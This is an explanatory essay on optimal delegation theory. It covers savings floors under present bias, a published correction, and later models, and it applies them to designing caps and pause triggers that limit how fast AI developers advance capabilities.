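Trying to improve on a floor shows why the condition is needed. Suppose the planner forbids a narrow range of savings levels above the floor but permits the levels at either end. People who would have chosen a level in between must now move to one end. The planner gains from those who move to higher savings and loses from those who move to lower savings. If the density is falling steeply, the affected group contains many more low types, who move to higher savings, so the gap raises her payoff. Amador and colleagues prove in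 their supplement that such a gap helps wherever G is decreasing, and that no gap helps if Assumption A holds.

That still leaves money burning and every other permitted set to rule out. Amador and colleagues do this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard method for finding the best choice under constraints. Each type has a budget constraint, and the method gives each constraint a weight that measures how much the planner would gain if that constraint were slightly looser. No weight can be negative, because a looser budget never hurts the planner.

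Let Λ(θ) be the total weight on all types up to θ. The weights can't be negative, so Λ never falls as θ increases. If a floor is the best rule, the conditions for a maximum require Λ to equal G wherever people choose freely. Above θp, the proof sets Λ to 1. These weights are valid if G rises up to θp and is at most 1 there. Assumption A guarantees the first condition, and the definition of θp guarantees the second.

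In the running example, the weights are 0.1 on the lowest type, 0.6 spread over the types between 0.5 and 1, and 0.3 on type 1. The planner's objective is linear in u and w, and the average of any two feasible plans is also feasible. For problems of this kind, finding valid weights proves that no other plan does better.

If G decreases anywhere below θp, a floor would need negative weights there, and Amador and colleagues show that no savings floor is then the best rule. In *Random Cap*, Jia (2026) gives an example of a related problem in which changing only the distribution of types makes a permitted set with a gap better than every cap.

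### The correction

Two of the paper's claims about money burning are wrong as stated. According to Proposition 1, the planner never needs to burn money when there are two types. According to Proposition 2, the choice shared by the highest types uses up the whole budget. Attila Ambrus and Georgy Egorov corrected both claims in a 2013 comment in *Econometrica*. They showed that the best rule can involve money burning even with only two types, and that with a continuum of types it can involve money burning for the highest types.

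The mistake is easiest to see with two types. Suppose the high type's option leaves some money unused. The planner can raise the high type's consumption today and cut its consumption tomorrow so that the low type finds the option exactly as tempting as before. When she wants to keep the types apart, this change raises her payoff. The proof assumes that she can continue until the option uses the whole budget, but consumption tomorrow may reach zero before then.

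A constructed example shows this happening. Let utility be √c today and √k tomorrow, with an income of 1 and a severe bias of β = 0.25. Nine people in ten have θ = 1 and the tenth has θ = 4.5. The best rule permits just two options:

- consume 0.64 today and 0.36 tomorrow
- consume 0.9025 today and nothing tomorrow, wasting almost a tenth of the income

The low type values both options at 0.95 (the balanced one at 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 and the wasteful one at √0.9025), so he is just willing to take the balanced one. If the wasteful option let him consume his whole income today, he would value it at 1 and take it. The planner values the two-option rule at 1.6875, a single combination for everybody at 1.680 at most, and the best pair of options without waste at 1.668.

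Similar cases exist with a continuum of types. If types cluster tightly enough around 1 and 4.5, the planner's payoffs are nearly the same as in the example, and burning money on the highest types is still worthwhile. Those types save nothing, so the paper's claim that a minimum-savings requirement is always part of the best rule also needs qualifying.

By the corrected theorem, a continuous distribution with a highest possible type always has a best rule under which all types above θp make the same choice. If the utility of consuming nothing tomorrow is minus infinity, as with logarithmic utility, that choice uses the whole budget and so sets a savings floor. If that utility is finite, the shared choice may instead be to consume some of the budget today and nothing tomorrow, and waste the rest. In both cases, a floor with free choice above it is the best rule if and only if Assumption A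 holds.

The last part still holds because the original proof finds the best plan without requiring consumption tomorrow to be at least zero. Under Assumption A, that plan meets the requirement anyway, so it is still the best plan when the requirement is added. If Assumption A fails, forbidding a range of savings improves on the floor without wasting money, so the error doesn't affect that part either. The table above uses logarithmic utility, and its figures remain correct.

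### When there is no highest type

The case for a savings floor depends on the top of the distribution of θ, which measures how much a person needs to spend now. If θ has a maximum, then people above any point close to it are on average only slightly needier than people at that point. Present bias exaggerates their needs by more than this difference, so the planner limits how much they can spend now. If θ can be arbitrarily large, there may be no range where this holds.

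Amador and colleagues illustrate this with the Pareto distribution, in which the share of types above θ is (b/θ)^α for every θ above a minimum b. A small α means that very high types are relatively common. The average type above any point is always α/(α − 1) times that point, wherever the point is. Bias, meanwhile, makes a person choose as if his type were 1/β times its true value. The comparison between the two comes out the same at every level, so the best rule goes to an extreme:

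- If α is at least 1/(1 − β), the planner gives everyone the same combination.
- If α is smaller, she leaves everyone completely free.

With β = 0.8, the dividing line is α = 5. At α = 6, the average type above any point is 1.2 times that point, but people act as if their needs were 1.25 times what they are, so the planner allows no choice. At α = 3, the average is 1.5 times the point, so a person who wants to consume a lot today is likely enough to have a good reason that the planner never restricts him.

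If the distribution has a highest type, the floor returns, but it may affect few people. For example, if the distribution with α = 3 ends at ten times the lowest type, the floor binds only people above about 5.6 times the lowest type, or roughly one in 200. A planner in this position needs to know how common extreme cases are, and she is unlikely to have much data on them.

### More than two periods

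The result extends to any finite number of periods if each period's θ is independent of the earlier ones. In Amador and colleagues' working paper, k becomes the wealth a person carries into the next period, and W becomes the value of having that wealth with one fewer period to go. W still rises with wealth at a diminishing rate, so the two-period proof applies in each period. The planner sets a new minimum every period, based on the person's current wealth. With logarithmic utility and other functions of the same family, the minimum is a fixed share of wealth.

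People can't get around these minimums by saving in secret, since anyone who wants to save more can already do so openly. The extension covers only a finite number of periods. With infinitely many, later selves could punish earlier ones for overspending, and such threats can support many different outcomes.

The repeated argument works because the planner and the decision-maker agree about what wealth will be worth from the next period on, and disagree only about how much that future value counts compared with today. A decision-maker who discounts at a constant rate higher than the planner's also disagrees with the planner about the later periods. The working paper extends the result to that case only with logarithmic utility.

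The result also depends on spending needs being independent over time. If needs persist, a government with little need to spend today will probably have little need tomorrow. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, find that in that case the best rule chosen at the outset makes later limits depend on earlier spending.

### People who can resist temptation

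The model assumes that people give in to their bias completely, but Amador and colleagues extend the result to the many people who can resist it with some effort. In the extended model, resisting lowers a person's utility by φ times the gap between the most tempting option and the one he chooses, both measured by θU(c) + βW(k). If φ is very large, he stops resisting and behaves as in the original model. Otherwise he acts as if his β were (1 + βφ)/(1 + φ), which is closer to 1 than his actual β.

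Someone with β = 0.6 and φ = 1, for example, behaves like a person with β = 0.8. But with types spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 as before, his best floor is about 0.46, compared with 0.44 for a person whose β really is 0.8. The floor helps him more because it removes tempting options that he would otherwise need effort to resist. The best floor rises as resisting temptation takes more effort.

The condition on the distribution is also easier to meet in the extended model. When β and φ are the same for everyone, a floor is the best rule in the extended model for any distribution for which G never falls in the original one.

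### Locking the money away

If Assumption A holds, a person who foresees his bias can set up the best rule himself. He needs two accounts that pay the same return, one of which he cannot touch until tomorrow. In the running example, he puts 0.44 of his income into the locked account and keeps 0.56 available. Later he can still save more than 0.44 but not less, as under the planner's floor.

In *Self Control and Commitment* (2015), Beshears, Choi and colleagues had participants divide money between an account they could draw on freely and one that restricted withdrawals, with the restrictions varied at random. When both accounts paid the same interest, the restricted account attracted the most money when its restrictions were strictest. Unlike ordinary savers, who value easy access, people who foresee their own present bias would behave this way.

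People also differ in how biased they are, so a planner who sees someone consume a lot today can't tell whether that person has great needs or a strong bias. The person's choice depends only on the ratio θ/β, so the planner can treat that ratio as the person's type and work with the average θ of the people who share it. In the working paper, Amador and colleagues show that a floor is still the best rule under a modified version of Assumption A.

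Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Illiquidity*, reach a similar conclusion about retirement savings, although the people in their model don't foresee their bias. The government there requires contributions to accounts with different penalties for early withdrawal and shares the penalties out among everyone, which the 2006 model doesn't allow. If everyone has the same β, a single account with a penalty of 1 − β (20 percent at β = 0.8) comes close to the best result. If β varies between households, a fully accessible account combined with one locked until retirement comes close.

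## What the savings result says about an AI pause trigger

The 2006 paper is about people who save too little and doesn't mention AI, so applying it to a pause trigger is an inference, which is sound only if the two problems have the same structure. Amador and colleagues expect their result to apply beyond savings. It requires some disagreement between the person who writes the rule and the person who acts under it, but the source of the disagreement doesn't matter. In one of their examples, a child divides time between school and leisure and values school less than the parents do. The equivalent of the savings floor is a minimum amount of schooling.

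### From savings to caution

For an AI developer, the terms translate as follows.

| Savings problem | Pause rule |
|---|---|
| Consumption today | Capability progress now |
| Savings | Caution: progress put off, and safety work done in the meantime |
| Type (θ) | Private evidence that proceeding is worthwhile |
| Present bias (β) | The weight the developer gives to later harm, compared with the planner |
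| Minimum savings | A cap on pace or capability |

A floor on saving is also a cap on spending, because a person who must save at least 44 percent of his income can spend at most 56 percent. A trigger that requires a stop at a test score of 45 likewise caps capability. The developer can choose any level up to 45 but can't go further until its safeguards are ready.

Legislators have also proposed limiting the pace of AI development. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft in the US Congress called the SAFE AI Act. The act would allow CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to make companies set and keep to limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them.

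The analogy between saving money and slowing AI development holds only if slower progress now leaves people better protected later. Unspent money is still there tomorrow, but a developer that slows down may use the time to do safety research, sell its existing products or do very little.

### A worked example of a cap on pace

Suppose the planner's ideal pace of progress is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The developer learns the ideal pace from private evidence but wants to go 0.25 faster. The planner's loss is the square of the gap between the actual and ideal pace.

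- With complete freedom, the developer always goes 0.25 too fast, so the expected loss is 0.25² = 0.0625.
- If the planner fixes the pace at 0.5, the developer's evidence goes to waste and the expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.0833.
- If she caps the pace at 0.75, a developer whose ideal pace is below 0.5 still goes 0.25 too fast. The others all go at 0.75, which is at most 0.25 away from their ideal. The expected loss falls to 0.0417.

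No other cap does better. The cap binds developers whose ideal pace is between 0.5 and 1, and their average ideal is 0.75. As with the savings floor, the planner sets the limit she would choose if she knew only that a developer belonged to this group. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, Jain and Roy (2026) prove more generally that a cap is the best of all possible rules here if the planner can't use payments or lotteries. The result goes back to work by Holmström in 1977. Jain and Roy's formula also gives the best cap for other biases.

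| Bias | Best cap | Developers it binds | Loss with complete freedom | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20% | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 50% | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.5 or more, the planner does best to ignore the developer's evidence and set the pace at 0.5.

She doesn't need to find the best cap exactly. With a bias of 0.25, a cap of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.0462 and a cap of 0.6 gives 0.0484, both well below the 0.0625 loss under complete freedom. Even a cap of 1, the fastest pace she could want, reduces the loss to 0.0521. A cap does worse than complete freedom only if it is below 0.5.

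### Extra caution is always allowed

The cap sets only a maximum pace. If the planner replaces a fixed pace of 0.5 with a cap of 0.5, the developer can go more slowly whenever its evidence is bad, and the expected loss falls from 0.0833 to 0.0625. The planner gives up nothing by allowing this, because the developer leans towards going ahead. If its evidence still makes it want to slow down, the same evidence would make her want to go even slower.

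A pause rule should therefore allow a developer to continue after passing a test, without requiring it to. But a minimum speed may help when the decision-maker is too cautious, as Guillouet and Martimort found for overconfident officeholders.

Rewarding progress below the cap causes a subtler problem, because a developer that earns a subsidy for each step has a reason to continue even after its own evidence points to danger. Financial regulators may have made this mistake with "regulatory sandboxes", which let firms test new products under relaxed rules. In a legal review, Allen (2025) complains that regulators became cheerleaders for the firms they had admitted and helped harmful products such as predatory loans to spread. Koh and Sanguanmoo discuss this review in the 2025 version of *Robust Technology Regulation* (first posted in 2024).

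### The cap binds hardest on the strongest case

Under a cap of 0.75, a developer whose ideal pace is 0.5 wants 0.75 and gets it. A developer whose ideal pace is 1 wants 1.25 but also gets 0.75, which is slower than the planner would like. So the cap most restricts the developer with the best reasons to go fast.

As with the savings floor, she accepts this cost because she can't tell good reasons from bias. The developer that requests a pace of 0.9 has an ideal pace of 0.65, so its request is too high. If she raised the cap for anyone who claimed to have strong evidence, every developer that wanted to go faster would make the claim. A persuasive private argument for continuing is therefore not a reason to lift the trigger.

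The same pattern appears when the decision-maker learns by experimenting. In *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, Guo (2016) studies a decision-maker who tries out a project of unknown quality, values its successes more than the planner does, and has a private opinion about how good it is likely to be. The best rule leaves pessimists completely free and restricts optimists. Pessimists still experiment too much under this rule, and the most optimistic people experiment too little.

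### When the only choice is to pause or go ahead

A planner can't cap a decision whose only options are going ahead and pausing. Suppose going ahead brings an immediate benefit between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows the benefit. Going ahead also causes an expected later harm of h, which both the planner and the developer know. Pausing is worth 0.

The planner wants the developer to go ahead if the benefit exceeds h. The developer goes ahead if it exceeds βh. The benefits that lead it to go ahead are spread evenly between βh and 2, so they average 1 + βh/2. Discretion is worth having only if this average exceeds the harm. Otherwise an unconditional pause is better, which happens when

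h > 2/(2 − β).

At β = 0.7, the dividing line is a harm of about 1.54. At a harm of 1.2, the developer goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds 0.84. This is worth 0.13 to the planner, compared with 0.16 if she could see the benefit and decide for herself. At a harm of 1.8, the developer goes ahead whenever the benefit exceeds 1.26, and the planner loses 0.06 on average. An unconditional pause is then better, and she gives up little by choosing it because even perfect information would be worth only 0.01 to her.

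The level of harm above which the planner should impose a pause falls as the developer's bias grows, from 1.82 at β = 0.9 to 1.33 at β = 0.5. A developer that ignores the harm completely always goes ahead, so the planner should impose a pause whenever the harm exceeds the average benefit of 1.

A small change in the estimated harm can therefore switch the best rule from complete freedom to a complete ban. If the developer can go ahead partway, such as by training a model without releasing it, the planner has options in between. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft SAFE AI Act, it would provide for both situations by letting the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model outright and by setting limits on growth that restrict developers by degrees.

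### Put verifiable evidence into the trigger

A rule can depend directly on facts that outsiders can verify, but these are usually only some of the facts relevant to the decision. The planner should write the verifiable facts into the trigger and keep the rule rigid about the rest.

In the pace example, suppose an outside test can show whether the ideal pace is above or below 0.5. The best rule then has two caps, 0.75 for a developer that passes and 0.25 for one that fails. The expected loss falls from 0.0417 to 0.0208. A test that identifies the correct quarter of the range would reduce it to 0.0052.

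With either test, every developer goes exactly as fast as its cap allows. The rule leaves developers less discretion than a single cap of 0.75 does, but it responds better to the facts because speed now depends on the test result instead of the developer's judgement.

A test can also help when the only choice is to pause or go ahead. Suppose outsiders can verify whether the benefit exceeds 1. If the harm is 1.2, a rule that permits going ahead only after passing this test is worth 0.15, close to the ideal 0.16. If the harm is 1.8, the test is useless. Those who pass have an average benefit of 1.5 and those who would choose to go ahead average 1.63, both below the harm, so the planner still has to order a pause. A trigger needs a test that separates cases near the benefit level at which the planner's own decision would change.

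Public evidence about the developer's bias is useful too. In Jain and Roy's model, headquarters consults a manager who privately knows local conditions. Headquarters learns nothing about those conditions from a public forecast of strong demand, but the forecast makes the manager want to expand further than headquarters does. The best cap therefore depends on the forecast. The most useful forecast reveals a large conflict, because headquarters then knows when to take away the manager's discretion.

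An AI rule could work similarly. News that a rival is about to release a model gives a developer more reason to hurry without making its own model any safer. If outsiders can verify the news, the rule could tighten the cap automatically. In the pace example, a rise in the bias from 0.1 to 0.4 would lower the best cap from 0.9 to 0.6. A developer would probably ask for a looser cap instead, arguing that it must not fall behind.

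All of this assumes that the test gives a clear answer and costs nothing, but AI evaluations are often ambiguous and verification costs money.

### Irreversible harm

A person who saves too little this year has less to live on later, but the planner can set a new minimum next year based on what remains. After an AI catastrophe, there may be nothing left to set a limit for. The multi-period savings result therefore doesn't carry over to AI without further argument.

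In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a firm's progress is irreversible, just as people who have learned to build a bomb can't unlearn it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks. The regulator doesn't know what the firm might discover, so she looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result.

In the 2025 version of the paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this guarantee comes from free choice up to a hard limit, with no tax or subsidy on progress below it. The limit is where the regulator would stop if she made the decision herself, and it moves only in response to her own information. Drug regulators do something similar when they let a company test a new drug on more people only after reviewing the results of the previous phase.

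This resembles the 2006 rule, though the reasoning is different. Amador and colleagues' planner knows how common each type is and maximizes an average, whereas this regulator prepares for the worst case. Both arguments lead to a limit with free choice below it, which is some evidence that the savings result still applies to AI pauses when the harm is irreversible.

The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose 60 of every 100 technologies are safe. A firm will take the next step if it is at least 80 percent sure of safety, while the regulator would require 90 percent. The firm's tests expose 25 of the 40 dangerous technologies, which leaves 60 safe and 15 dangerous. A firm whose technology passes is therefore exactly 80 percent sure that it is safe, and goes ahead. The tests gave the firm good reason to be more confident, but the regulator would still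 stop if she had the same information.

She can't distinguish this firm from one that is 99 percent sure, because both want to continue. But if a firm stops below the limit, she can infer that she would have stopped by then too. So in either case she has no reason to abandon the rule partway through.

### Unbounded stakes

The savings floor depends on θ having a maximum. Amador and colleagues point out that this amounts to assuming that nobody who was free to choose would save almost nothing. For AI, the assumption means that no private evidence could justify giving up almost all protection against later harm. Someone who thinks AI might end most disease, or prevent a hostile country from gaining a decisive lead, may reject it. If very large benefits are common enough, the planner should set no limit at all, as in the Pareto example.

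Very large harms have the opposite effect. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that if a technology's possible harm outgrows its possible benefit as it advances, the regulator's worst-case loss is unbounded without a hard limit. They argue that even a slight difference between the firm's and the regulator's attitudes to risk can lead to very bad outcomes, because a mildly optimistic firm can go further at every stage.

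Their regulator considers only the worst case, so she keeps the limit however large the possible benefits are. A planner who goes by the average outcome has to decide, with little evidence, whether extreme benefits or extreme harms are more likely. People who accept everything else in the translation can therefore still disagree about whether to have a limit.

### When the developer knows no more than the planner

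Discretion is valuable only if the developer has learned something. An AI company may not understand its own model well, and its staff may be confident only because nothing has gone wrong so far.

In the pace example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the developer has learned the ideal pace. Otherwise it knows only the average, 0.5, and wants to go at 0.75. The planner can't tell which is the case. A cap of 0.75 then has an expected loss of 0.094, which is worse than fixing the pace at 0.5. The best cap is about 0.56, with an expected loss of 0.070. If the chance that the developer is informed falls to 20 percent, the best cap is about 0.52.

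So doubts about what the developer knows are a reason to tighten the cap, but not to forbid the developer from going more slowly, since an informed developer may still have evidence of danger.

The regulator may even know more than the developer about some dangers, because a government can compare several companies' models and may have secret intelligence about who would misuse them. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model excludes this possibility by assuming that the developer knows everything the regulator knows. Sharing the extra information may lead the developer to stop earlier voluntarily, and a regulator who can't share it can still use it to set the limit. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would give the regulator more information of its own.

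### When the bias is disregard for others

A β below 1 can also stand for disregard of harm to other people. Amador and colleagues derive this from a model in which everyone benefits from what their neighbours consume of one good, such as a well-kept house. Each person's utility is

θU(c) + βW(k) + (1 − β) × (the average of W(k) over everyone).

Nobody can noticeably change the average, so each person maximizes θU(c) + βW(k), as a present-biased saver does. When the planner averages everyone's utility, the two weights on W add up to 1, so she again maximizes the average of θU(c) + W(k). If she can only remove options, her problem is the same as the savings problem, and the rule becomes a minimum for the good that benefits the neighbours.

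Koh and Sanguanmoo use a similar β for a firm that counts its benefits in full but only a share β of the harm. This interpretation makes β easier to estimate. If a firm worth $100 billion caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most a tenth of the damage, so β would be no higher than 0.1 if we ignore the firm's reputation and its managers' consciences. In the all-or-nothing example, an unconditional pause is then better than discretion once the expected harm exceeds about 1.05.

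In the savings model β is a fixed number, but the share of the harm that a company bears shrinks once the harm exceeds what it can pay. A company may therefore be careful about ordinary accidents and much less careful about catastrophes. Its good record on small harms would be weak evidence about its β for large ones.

Amador and colleagues acknowledge that economists usually address harm to others with a tax, which the savings model leaves out. Governments have used both payments and quantity limits against pollution. In the all-or-nothing example with β = 0.7 and a harm of 1.2, the company ignores 0.36 of the harm. If it has to pay a fee of 0.36 to go ahead, it does so only when the benefit exceeds 1.2, as the planner wants. The fee uses the company's private information without a cap, but the planner has to know the size of the harm to set it.

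If the regulator doesn't know it, she could make the company pay after the harm happens. The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. Liability works better for a company that disregards others than for one that is present-biased, because a present-biased company also gives too little weight to a payment due later. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. Koh and Sanguanmoo add that courts can establish whether a technology is harmful only if someone develops it far enough to find out, and the regulator may be trying to prevent that development.

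## Cases where a single cutoff is not the best rule

A single cap works in the pace example because the ideal pace is equally likely to be anywhere in its range. Real evidence may be more clustered, with tests usually showing that a model is either close to the danger level or far below it. The probability density of the ideal pace then falls steeply after each cluster, which can break the condition (Assumption A) that makes a savings floor the best rule. The planner may then do better by banning some intermediate paces while allowing slower and faster ones.

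### Two speeds with nothing between

In an example from Jia, the planner's ideal pace is either 0.4 or 0.9, with equal probability. The developer knows which it is and wants to go 0.1 faster. As before, the planner's loss is the square of the gap between the actual and ideal pace.

If she permits only 0.4 and 0.9, she loses nothing. A developer near danger would like to go at 0.5, but it chooses 0.4 because that is much closer to 0.5 than 0.9 is. A developer far from danger would like to go at 1 and chooses 0.9.

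No cap can achieve this, because a cap that holds the first developer to 0.4 also holds back the second. Under the best cap, 0.9, the developer near danger goes at 0.5, and the expected loss is 0.005. Jia shows that a rule with a gap between the two allowed speeds still does better than any cap under a smooth distribution if types cluster tightly enough around the two values. For example, if the ideal pace is evenly spread within 0.05 of 0.4 or 0.9, the expected loss is 0.0008 with the two speeds and 0.0054 with the best cap.

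The gap sorts developers without an outside test, because one near danger finds the fast option too fast. A stronger bias makes this harder.

| Bias | Best two speeds | Loss with two speeds | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 and 0.9 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 and 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.045 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 and 1.05 | 0.0225 | 0.0625 |

When the bias exceeds 0.25, a developer near danger would choose a speed of 0.9 over 0.4, so the planner has to raise both speeds to get the two kinds of developer to choose differently. At a bias of 0.5, offering two speeds does no better than fixing the speed at 0.65.

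An AI rule of this kind would allow a slow regime, perhaps small upgrades with a long safety review after each, and a fast regime close to normal development, but nothing in between. A developer whose tests indicate nearby danger might want to go slightly beyond the slow regime. Because the rule forbids this and the developer considers the fast regime too dangerous, it stays in the slow one. A developer that doesn't care about the danger would choose the fast regime whatever its test results, so the gap between regimes can't replace outside checks on reckless companies.

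The planner also needs to be right that the evidence clusters. Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the ideal pace for some developers is 0.65. Because of the bias they want 0.75, so they choose 0.9 over 0.4 and go much too fast. Once they make up more than about 9 percent of developers, a cap of 0.9 does better than the two speeds. If the planner knew about them, she could add 0.65 as a third speed and lose nothing. But AI evaluations often give ambiguous results, so she should expect cases throughout the middle, which makes a cap the safer choice.

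### When a gap costs more than it gains

Suppose the ideal pace is again evenly spread between 0 and 1, the bias is 0.25, and the planner forbids paces between 0.5 and 0.6. Developers who wanted 0.5 to 0.55 drop to 0.5, and those who wanted 0.55 to 0.6 rise to 0.6. The planner's loss falls by 0.0117 on average for the first group and rises by 0.0133 for the second, because squared loss grows faster as the error grows. The groups are the same size, so the ban raises her average loss. The ban would lower it if the first group were more than about 14 percent larger than the second, with each group still evenly spread.

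Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, give a general condition for a constant bias b. If f is the density of the planner's ideal pace, a cap with free choice below it is the best rule when

f′/f > −1/b

over the whole range. At a bias of 0.25, the density may fall by at most about 4 percent for each rise of 0.01 in the ideal pace. At 0.1 the limit is about 10 percent. As in the savings problem, a weaker bias makes the condition easier to meet. Two tight clusters break it because the density drops almost to zero just past each one.

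Economists call the choice of a permitted set the delegation problem. Holmström, who posed it in 1977, proved that the best permitted set is an interval when types are evenly spread, losses are quadratic and the bias is constant. An interval allows everything between two limits, and a cap is an interval whose lower limit never binds.

Later work relaxed each of these assumptions. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) kept the squared losses but let the bias vary with the private information. They found that an interval is best when the two parties' preferences are sufficiently aligned.

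*The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2013) also allows other kinds of loss. Its simplest result covers a decision-maker who always wants to go further than the planner, where the difference between their payoffs depends only on the action and not on his private information. A cap that binds some types but not all is then the best rule if the density never falls and his utility is never more than twice as curved as hers. Curvature matters because a gap in the allowed actions spreads choices out, and this spread lowers the planner's payoff more when her utility curves more sharply.

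Amador and Bagwell use the theory to explain why members of the World Trade Organization agree on maximum tariffs instead of exact ones. In their model, a government charges the maximum only when domestic industry puts it under strong political pressure. Many members charge less than their maximum, but this doesn't show that the cap is too loose. The same would hold for a cap on AI progress that few developers reached in a given year.

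### A developer that responds too little to evidence

A gap can help even when the evidence is evenly spread. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) notes that a gap can push a decision-maker towards more extreme choices when his preferred action responds less to the evidence than the planner's.

Suppose that as the evidence improves from worst to best, the planner's ideal pace rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8, but the developer's preferred pace rises only from 0.4 to 0.6. The best rule allows only two paces, 0.35 and 0.65, although the developer would never freely choose either. The expected loss is 0.0075, compared with 0.0133 under complete freedom and 0.03 at a fixed pace of 0.5.

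Melumad and Shibano worked out this case in 1991. The two-speed rule is best if the planner's ideal speed responds to the evidence more than twice as strongly as the developer's, and if she wants to go slower than the developer on the worst evidence and faster on the best.

Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo (2025), in *Generalized Delegation*, reach that result too and add a case in which the best rule forbids a middle range of paces but allows some choice on either side. The planner wants a pace of 0 on bad evidence and 1 on good evidence, with a quick change in between, while the developer's preferred pace rises steadily from 0 to 1. If the change takes up the middle quarter of the evidence, the best rule permits any pace up to about 0.07 or above about 0.93. The expected loss is 0.017, compared with 0.047 under complete freedom. The small range at each end gives developers with middling evidence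 an alternative to stopping completely or going at full speed.

An AI developer might well respond too little to bad evidence, since changing a release date is expensive. It is less clear that a planner would ever want to hurry a developer when the evidence is good. If she wouldn't, this argument for a gap doesn't apply.

### Using a gap to encourage testing

Ball and Gao's main result concerns a decision-maker who has to pay to learn anything. Suppose a developer with a bias of 0.1 knows only that the ideal pace is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It can spend money on tests that may reveal the ideal pace. If it learns nothing, it wants to go at 0.6, which a cap of 0.9 allows.

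Suppose the planner also forbids paces between 0.4 and 0.8. A developer that has learned nothing must then choose one end of the gap, which makes ignorance worse for it and raises the value of learning the truth by 43 percent in this example. If the tests fail and the developer goes at 0.4, the planner is no worse off than before, because 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from the average ideal of 0.5. If the tests succeed, the gap leaves her worse off because it rules out some well-informed choices. She gains overall if the gap raises the chance of a successful test by more than about 7 percent of its previous level.

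Ball and Gao prove that when the bias is small, the best rule combines a cap with a gap around the choice an uninformed decision-maker would make. They also find that the planner may prefer a slightly biased decision-maker to an unbiased one. An unbiased, uninformed developer would go at 0.5, which is also the planner's ideal, so any gap that penalized ignorance would also move the developer away from that point.

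In the example, the uninformed developer is indifferent between 0.4 and 0.8. If its bias is even slightly stronger than the planner thinks, it will choose 0.8 and go fast without knowing whether that is safe. The planner can reduce this risk by raising the top of the gap. Where outsiders can verify that a developer has run the tests properly, requiring the tests is safer.

### Information that persists

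A developer whose model is close to the danger level will probably still be close to it a year later, so evidence from one year often helps predict the next. Halac and Yared study similar persistence in a government's need to spend. In each period the government privately learns whether that need is low or high. When it is low, present bias tempts the government to claim it is high and borrow more.

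When needs persist, the planner can use tomorrow's borrowing limit to discourage a false claim today. After a claim of high need, she sets tomorrow's limit higher than will be sensible at that point.

The government doesn't see tomorrow's loose limit as a reward, because its bias affects only the present. It agrees with the planner about tomorrow and doesn't want to overspend then. It minds the loose limit more if its need today is actually low, because its need will probably be low again tomorrow, when the extra spending would do little good.

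Halac and Yared illustrate this with three periods, needs of 2 or 3, β = 0.6 and δ = 0.9. Suppose each need has an 80 percent chance of continuing into the next period. After a high need, the best savings rate for the middle period, considered alone, is about 46 percent of the remaining resources. Lowering that rate by one percentage point hurts a government that lied about its need nearly five times as much as one that told the truth. If needs were independent across periods, both governments would lose the same amount, so the threat would not deter lying.

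The best rule also depends on the more distant past. The threat is more useful when a low need was likely, which depends on the need in the period before. A report of low need resets the rule. During a run of high needs, the limits alternate between looser and tighter, because a loose limit in the next period also reduces the temptation to lie in that period. A smaller threat is then enough for the period after it.

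When tomorrow arrives, the threat of a loose limit has already influenced the government's earlier choice. Before anyone learns that day's need, both the planner and the government would rather return to the ordinary limit. But if the government expects them to rewrite the rule, it has no reason to fear the loose limit, so the threat fails. Halac and Yared therefore also describe a rule that no later planner would want to rewrite, though it gives up the benefit of the threat. This rule sets the best limit each period, given that later limits will follow the same principle, and depends only on the current debt and the previous period's need.

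The threat would work poorly for AI. It would mean warning a developer that if it claims to be far from danger this year, next year's cap will be too loose. A developer with only a present bias might fear that, but one that disregards harm to others would welcome it. If the developer's claim was false, the loose cap could also let it cross the danger level.

Later rewriting can still undermine an AI pause rule. The rule may include a provision that deters bad behaviour early on but looks pointless later. If developers expect the provision to be removed at that point, they will ignore it from the start.

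The milder rule is easier to adapt, since this year's cap could depend on last year's evidence. A company that writes its own rule already has that evidence, but an outside regulator would need the company to disclose it.

### When the planner doesn't know how strong the bias is

Suppose the ideal pace is evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the developer's bias is either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability. If the planner knew the bias, she would set the cap at 0.9 for the smaller one and 0.6 for the larger, and her average loss would be 0.042. If she doesn't know it, the best single cap is about 0.71, and her average loss is 0.047. With no cap, the loss would be 0.085, so a cap keeps most of its value even when she doesn't know the bias.

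This cap is tighter than the 0.75 she would choose for the average bias of 0.25. Her loss from excessive speed is the square of the bias, so the stronger bias affects her choice more. Uncertainty about a developer's motives is therefore a reason to set a somewhat stricter cap.

The planner can't improve on the single cap by offering 0.9 to developers with a weak bias and 0.6 to the others, because every developer would claim a weak bias. Other sets of terms might separate the two groups, but *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias* shows that if the planner can't use payments and her utility is curved sharply enough, one cap for everybody is the best rule, whatever the mix of biases.

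A gap needs more care because the planner has to design it for the strongest bias she considers plausible. In Jia's example, permitting 0.4 and 0.9 works perfectly at a bias of 0.1. But if the bias is 0.3, developers near danger choose 0.9, and the expected loss is 0.125. A planner who thinks 0.3 is possible should permit 0.45 and 0.95 instead, which loses only 0.0025 at either bias.

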